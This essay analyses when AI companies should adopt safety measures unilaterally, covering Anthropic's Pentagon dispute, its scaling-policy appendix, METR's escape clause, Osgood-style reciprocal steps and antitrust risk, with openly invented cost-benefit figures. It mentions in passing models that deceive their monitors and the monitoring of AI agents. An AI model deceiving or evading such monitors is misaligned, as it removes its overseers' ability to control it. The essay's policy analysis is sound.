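Anthropic was the company best placed to gain from OpenAI's August pause. It had published more about the risks of its models than any competitor, so it is hard to describe the shift as one from a careful developer to a careless one. It would also be wrong to assume that Anthropic was the more careful of the two, given its containment failures and METR's doubts about its monitoring. Whether the third premise holds depends on which developer gains, and it is more plausible when that developer releases model weights without much testing.

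Anthropic's dispute with the US military shows how quickly a competitor can replace a company that keeps its restrictions. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

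This happened days after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Mowshowitz thought the company deserved credit for its refusal, and concluded that people can hope for more from an AI company that takes a stand now than from one that promises to take one later.

The work moved, as the objection predicts, but it is less clear that the danger moved with it. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those limits hold, Anthropic's refusal may have helped to establish them, since it had made them a subject of national debate. If they don't, the military got what it wanted from a more accommodating supplier. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the limits hold, because they can't see how the military uses the models.

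Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a poor guide to most safeguards, because the customer Anthropic was restricting was a government that could punish it. A company that filters weapons questions or isolates its test systems doesn't normally face retaliation from the president. Anthropic's later growth suggests that losing the Pentagon's business did it little commercial harm, but doesn't show how much political influence the company lost in the dispute.

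### Does a leading position give influence over safety?

Anthropic's fear of losing its ability to do safety research has some basis, because some of that research needs the most capable models. A company can't study how a model deceives its monitors without a model that can do it, and it needs a product with many users to learn how people attack its filters.

An organization doesn't seem to need to be in the lead to influence other companies. Anthropic published its most widely copied idea, the safety framework, when OpenAI's models were generally ahead of its own. METR has never sold an AI model, and Honda was far smaller than the carmakers whose claims it discredited. Each had something that others could adopt or test, which mattered more than its rank.

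Karnofsky's point about offering a truce is the best argument for needing the lead itself. But it only supports being one of the few companies whose agreement matters, which is less demanding than being first. A developer that drops from first to second for a month is still one of those companies, while one that stops for two years may not be. The premise is therefore a much stronger objection to long pauses than to short ones.

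It also assumes that a careful leader would use its influence well. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If they are right, a lead large enough for one company to set the industry's terms would be dangerous in itself, even if Anthropic held it.

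### When would losing the lead outweigh the benefits?

The last premise is a comparison. Let *D* be a safeguard's direct risk reduction and *I* its indirect value. Let *q* be how much the safeguard raises the chance that the company loses its leading position, and *H* the extra harm to expect if it does. The safeguard is worth adopting when

*D* + *I* > *q* × *H*

In the three-company example, A's filter was worth 25.2 units in total. Suppose that A falling behind the frontier would cause 60 units of extra harm. The filter is then worth having unless it raises the chance of that happening by more than 42 percentage points. A filter with a computing overhead of about 1% would surely raise it by far less. If it raised the chance by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 0.6 units.

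A six-month pause by a company with a one-month lead might raise the chance by 80 points. The expected loss would then be 48 units, so the pause would have to be worth almost twice as much as the filter. The pause might be worth that much if it prevented a serious accident inside the company, but the company would need good evidence that such an accident was likely.

The answer is just as sensitive to *H*, which depends on how careful the next company is. If A's successor at the frontier were nearly as careful as A, and *H* were only 10 units, then the filter would do more good than harm even if A were certain to lose the lead. A company that cites this objection should therefore be able to name the rival it is worried about and explain what that rival does worse. OpenAI's clause comes close to requiring this, because OpenAI must confirm what the other developer did and publish evidence that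 its own safeguards are still better. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it set no such test beyond the comparison with competitors required in its Risk Reports.

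## Which safeguards are worth adopting alone?

A safeguard is worth adopting alone when its direct and indirect gains together exceed the added chance of losing the lead (*q*) multiplied by the extra harm if that happens (*H*).

In the three-company example, A's filter had a direct gain of 9 units and an indirect gain of 16.2. Suppose that losing the lead would cause 100 units of extra harm, as much as the misuse of all three companies' models. This is a harsher assumption than the 60 units used earlier. The break-even point is then

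*q* = (9 + 16.2) / 100 = 25.2%

Suppose also that a cheap classifier raises the chance of losing the lead by 5 percentage points, a long pause raises it by 40, and each has the same gains as the filter, 25.2 units. The classifier's expected loss is 5 units, so A's decision to adopt it has a net benefit of 20.2 units. The pause's expected loss is 40 units, so it does a net harm of 14.8 units.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *q* or *H* for a real company. It is therefore useful to check how much the assumptions would have to change to alter each verdict.

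| Change to the assumptions | Total gain | Classifier | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | Passes (loss of 5) | Fails (loss of 40) |
| Rivals never copy A | 9 | Passes (5) | Fails (40) |
| Rivals never copy A, and 90% of the blocked harm moves elsewhere | 3.6 | Fails (5) | Fails (40) |
| A's example adds 40 points to the chance of universal adoption, not 20 | 41.4 | Passes (5) | Passes (40) |
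| Losing the lead causes 60 units of harm | 25.2 | Passes (3) | Passes (24) |
| The measure prevents accidents inside the companies, not misuse | 46.8 | Passes (5) | Passes (40) |

The case for adopting the classifier alone is strong because its direct gain is enough to offset its expected loss. The case would fail only if nobody copied the classifier and nearly all the blocked harm moved elsewhere, or if A's caution discouraged rivals from adopting it. If A's move made universal adoption 5 percentage points less likely, the total gain would fall to 4.95 units, just below the expected loss.

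The conclusion about the pause depends much more on the assumptions. The last row is probably the most realistic, because a company that pauses usually does so to repair its own systems, and the accidents it prevents there don't move to a competitor. But even in that row, the pause is only narrowly worth adopting. If the repairs prevented 75% of accidents instead of 90%, the total gain would be 39 units, and the pause would no longer be worthwhile.

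### What makes a safeguard easy to follow

In the example, the indirect gain is 81 units multiplied by the rise in the chance that everyone adopts the safeguard. A company has little control over the 81 units, but it can choose and design safeguards that rivals are more likely to adopt.

An inexpensive safeguard is less likely to make the company fall behind, and rivals have less reason to refuse it. If the company publishes its method, rivals don't have to repeat the research, and if it also publishes the cost, their engineers can cite a real figure when arguing for the safeguard. Verification by outsiders matters because a rival that suspects the safeguard is fake or ineffective has no reason to copy it.

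People also have to know that the safeguard exists. Amodei writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he has an interest in believing that this strategy works. But the mechanism is plausible, and it can only work for safeguards that job candidates have heard of.

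Amodei thinks example-setting works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for others. He admits that a company that stays ahead in order to raise other companies' safety standards also speeds up the whole field. The fewer resources a safeguard takes, the less this matters, because the company can set the example without slowing down or racing.

Safeguards already in use differ a good deal on these features.

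| Safeguard | Cost to the company | What rivals can see | How easily they can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | About 1% more computing power in the latest version | Published methods and costs, and the refusals themselves | Fairly easily, unless they release their model weights |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Roughly 20% of the computing power of the activity monitored | An outline and a cost estimate | With a lot of engineering |
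| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Whatever the evaluators may publish | Easily, if they will give outsiders access |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research | A short delay | Little, unless evaluators confirm it | Easily |

One advantage of the classifiers is that a rival can check that they are running by opening an account and trying to get past them, rather than taking Anthropic's word for it. It can't check a waiting period inside Anthropic this way.

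A cheap safeguard may, however, do less to influence rivals. In the laboratory games described earlier, followers responded more to a good example when it had cost the leader something. A company may therefore have to choose between a safeguard that rivals can easily afford and one that convinces them the company is serious.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company that can't justify adopting a safeguard alone can still offer to adopt it if its rivals do. Suppose company A says it will pause only if B and C pause too, and the offer has a 20% chance of success. Universal adoption is worth 90 units, so the offer has an expected value of 18, and A runs almost no risk of losing its lead because it never pauses alone.

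For the pause, a conditional offer is worth 18 units, while pausing alone loses 14.8. For the classifier, A does slightly better by acting alone, which is worth 20.2 units after the expected loss. A conditional offer is probably less persuasive than an example, but even with only a 10% chance of success, it would be worth 9 units, still more than the lone pause.

The arithmetic assumes that A's rivals believe it would keep its side of the bargain, and that each company can tell what the others are doing. Both assumptions are doubtful for the promises AI companies have made so far.

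### METR's escape clause

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the original proposal for safety frameworks, warned that frameworks could increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones pressed ahead. It suggested that a developer could permit itself to keep building more capable models in some such cases. The developer would have to believe that the risk from others' work was unacceptably high and have exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation.

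A developer that used the clause would also have to tell its employees, its board and government authorities that it was doing so and that its development was "no longer safe". It would have to describe the catastrophic risks as immediate, admit that its systems contributed to them, and keep working with governments on limits for every developer.

This duty separates METR's clause from OpenAI's. OpenAI can lower its requirements only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, so it would be telling the public that the change was acceptable. Under METR's clause, a company would have to say that the situation was unacceptable and that it was going ahead anyway.

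Such a declaration would be valuable to governments but damaging to the company. Its customers might leave, its staff might resign, and anyone its models later harmed could quote the admission in court. The potential damage should discourage a company from using the clause lightly, but it also gives the company a reason to conclude that the risk is not quite high enough to require a declaration, or to rewrite its policy before the question comes up.

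A rival would have trouble checking any of the conditions. It could see lobbying, but not whether the developer had really run out of alternatives. METR's list of people to inform doesn't include other developers or the public, although if a developer told its whole workforce that their work was no longer safe, the news would probably leak within hours.

Karnofsky later thought the clause was based on a mistaken assumption that danger would appear when a company crossed a single line, early enough that it hadn't yet imposed serious risk on the world but late enough that it could persuade governments to act. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests suggest that a company can spend a long time unsure which side of the line it is on. A clause that requires the company to announce an immediate catastrophic risk is of no use during that time.

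Anthropic's promise to pause shows how differently people can read the same commitment. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement supporting the British government's call for capability scaling policies, described the 2023 framework as something the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. But Anthropic also warned in the framework that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, as Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A rival that read only the statement would have expected Anthropic to stop when its safeguards fell behind, while one that read the warning would have expected it to drop the commitment, roughly as it did in 2026.

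The current policy keeps part of METR's duty to declare. Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. This admission is less dramatic than METR's version, and therefore easier to make. If the comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve the report as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

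### The three scenarios in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with narrower promises, set out in Appendix A of the policy, whose force depends on what rival developers do. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Will it delay its models? |
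|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
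| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The first two promises don't apply until Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one.

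The two promises to delay make sense under the break-even rule. When Anthropic has a clear lead, it can wait without much risk of losing its position, so *q* is small. When all its capable rivals are careful, falling behind one of them would do little extra harm, so *H* is small. Anthropic makes no promise to delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is the situation it says looks likely.

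The policy also includes no promise for cases where Anthropic can't tell whether a scenario applies. Anthropic acknowledges in it that it will often lack the information to determine this and will have to use its judgment. Because the first two scenarios require clear or strong evidence, uncertainty about any one competitor is enough to release the company from the promises attached to them. A single developer could release Anthropic from the second promise by publishing nothing.

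Rivals, in turn, can't see how capable Anthropic's unreleased models are or how large it thinks its lead is, so they wouldn't know when a promise had come into force. Some outside checks would help. Once Anthropic has a highly capable model, it must get an external review of any Risk Report whose public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. It also commissions a review about once a year of whether it has followed its own procedures, though this review doesn't cover the results.

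Anthropic can change the promises quite easily. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so a rival might get no warning. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, two of which revised the definition of a highly capable model. It said the first of these revisions, in April, involved some substantive changes, and in July it admitted that the threshold had been hard to define precisely. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would therefore be relying on a condition that changed twice in four months. A rule requiring several months' notice before any weakening of Appendix A would make the promises more credible and burden the company little in ordinary times.

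Karnofsky regards Appendix A mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and doesn't claim that it solves the coordination problem. He thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. A stronger promise, such as pausing unless competitors are shown to be careless, could force the company into a sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. He does think the commitments could matter if other companies acted the same way. He expects that if Anthropic found a convincing way to rule out catastrophic misalignment, it would publicize the evidence or offer to share it privately. If every company did this, it would be harder for any of them to use ignorance of the others as an excuse.

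The policy doesn't stop Anthropic from pausing in other circumstances, and the company says it would strongly consider doing so. It has since given some evidence that it means this. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead, which is a larger sacrifice than anything Appendix A has required so far.

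### Small steps that invite a reply

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for rivals who don't trust each other's promises. The United States would try to reduce Cold War tensions through a series of small unilateral steps. It would announce each step in advance, carry it out on schedule whether or not the Soviet Union had promised anything, and invite the Soviets to reciprocate without demanding a particular step. The steps would be easy to verify and too small to endanger the country, which would keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. The United States would take larger steps only if the Soviets reciprocated.

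President John F. Kennedy tried something similar on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such tests. Years of negotiations and the fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis also contributed to the treaty. The United States gave up little by making the announcement, since it had finished a large series of tests the year before.

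Other countries could check Kennedy's promise because an atmospheric explosion spreads radioactive debris detectable from far away. Underground tests are harder to identify because they can be mistaken for earthquakes. The two sides couldn't agree on inspections for them, so the treaty left them out.

Small steps limit what a company loses by being wrong about its rivals. Suppose A splits the long pause into eight steps, each with an expected loss of 5 units, and gives up after two that nobody matches. It loses 10 units instead of 40 and learns something about its competitors. The promise doesn't have to bind A in a future crisis, because A completes each step before asking for anything. But a company can keep taking small steps without ever reaching one that makes much difference.

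Some of Anthropic's recent measures fit Osgood's ideas quite well, though the company has not said it was applying them. Its September commitment to embedded evaluators was small, public and open to checking. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. OpenAI said within a day that it would do the same, though the access it later gave was narrower.

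The 14-day waiting period seems to be a first step toward longer ones. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I really hope Google crushes them", 2026), Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could then extend. He thinks even 14 days would prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends.

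The six-week delay is a weaker invitation to competitors, however much Anthropic gave up for it, because they can't tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one. Anthropic disclosed it after deciding on it and hadn't published a start date to compare it with. This matters less if the extra time improves Anthropic's own security, since that benefit doesn't depend on how competitors respond.

A few hours after Amodei announced both measures, OpenAI published a proposal for shared safety standards. InfoQ presents it as a response to Amodei, but OpenAI was already moving in this direction. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick for AI capability. OpenAI does not appear to have adopted a waiting period, but five days is too short to conclude that it won't.

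A shared measure of AI progress would make it easier to check whether a rival had slowed down. It could also make the race more dangerous, because in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take fewer precautions when they know the race is close. Showing the measurements only to outside evaluators might reduce this risk.

Both companies also have to convince people that their steps are sincere. InfoQ quotes mostly hostile replies to Amodei and Altman, including one accusing the two companies of using fear of AI to become federally protected monopolies. If rival developers share that suspicion, they will treat an invitation to slow down as a commercial tactic.

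### When matching looks like collusion

Osgood's governments could legally respond to each other's steps, but companies that do so may face an antitrust suit. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports on a lawsuit accusing the four developers of agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. The plaintiffs are four consumers who based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They cite Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

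The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that adopts a safeguard entirely on its own has made no agreement. The legal risk arises when it publicly invites a competitor to match the step and the competitor publicly accepts, which is how Osgood's method is supposed to work. A matched delay looks riskier than a matched weapons filter because a delay keeps products from customers, while a filter leaves the companies free to compete on everything else.

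The suit could make companies more cautious about replying to one another even if it fails. Amodei wants the US government to grant a narrow waiver for safety discussions between competitors. Constantin notes that the European Union can't grant one in the same way, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Its only comparable guidance on standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.
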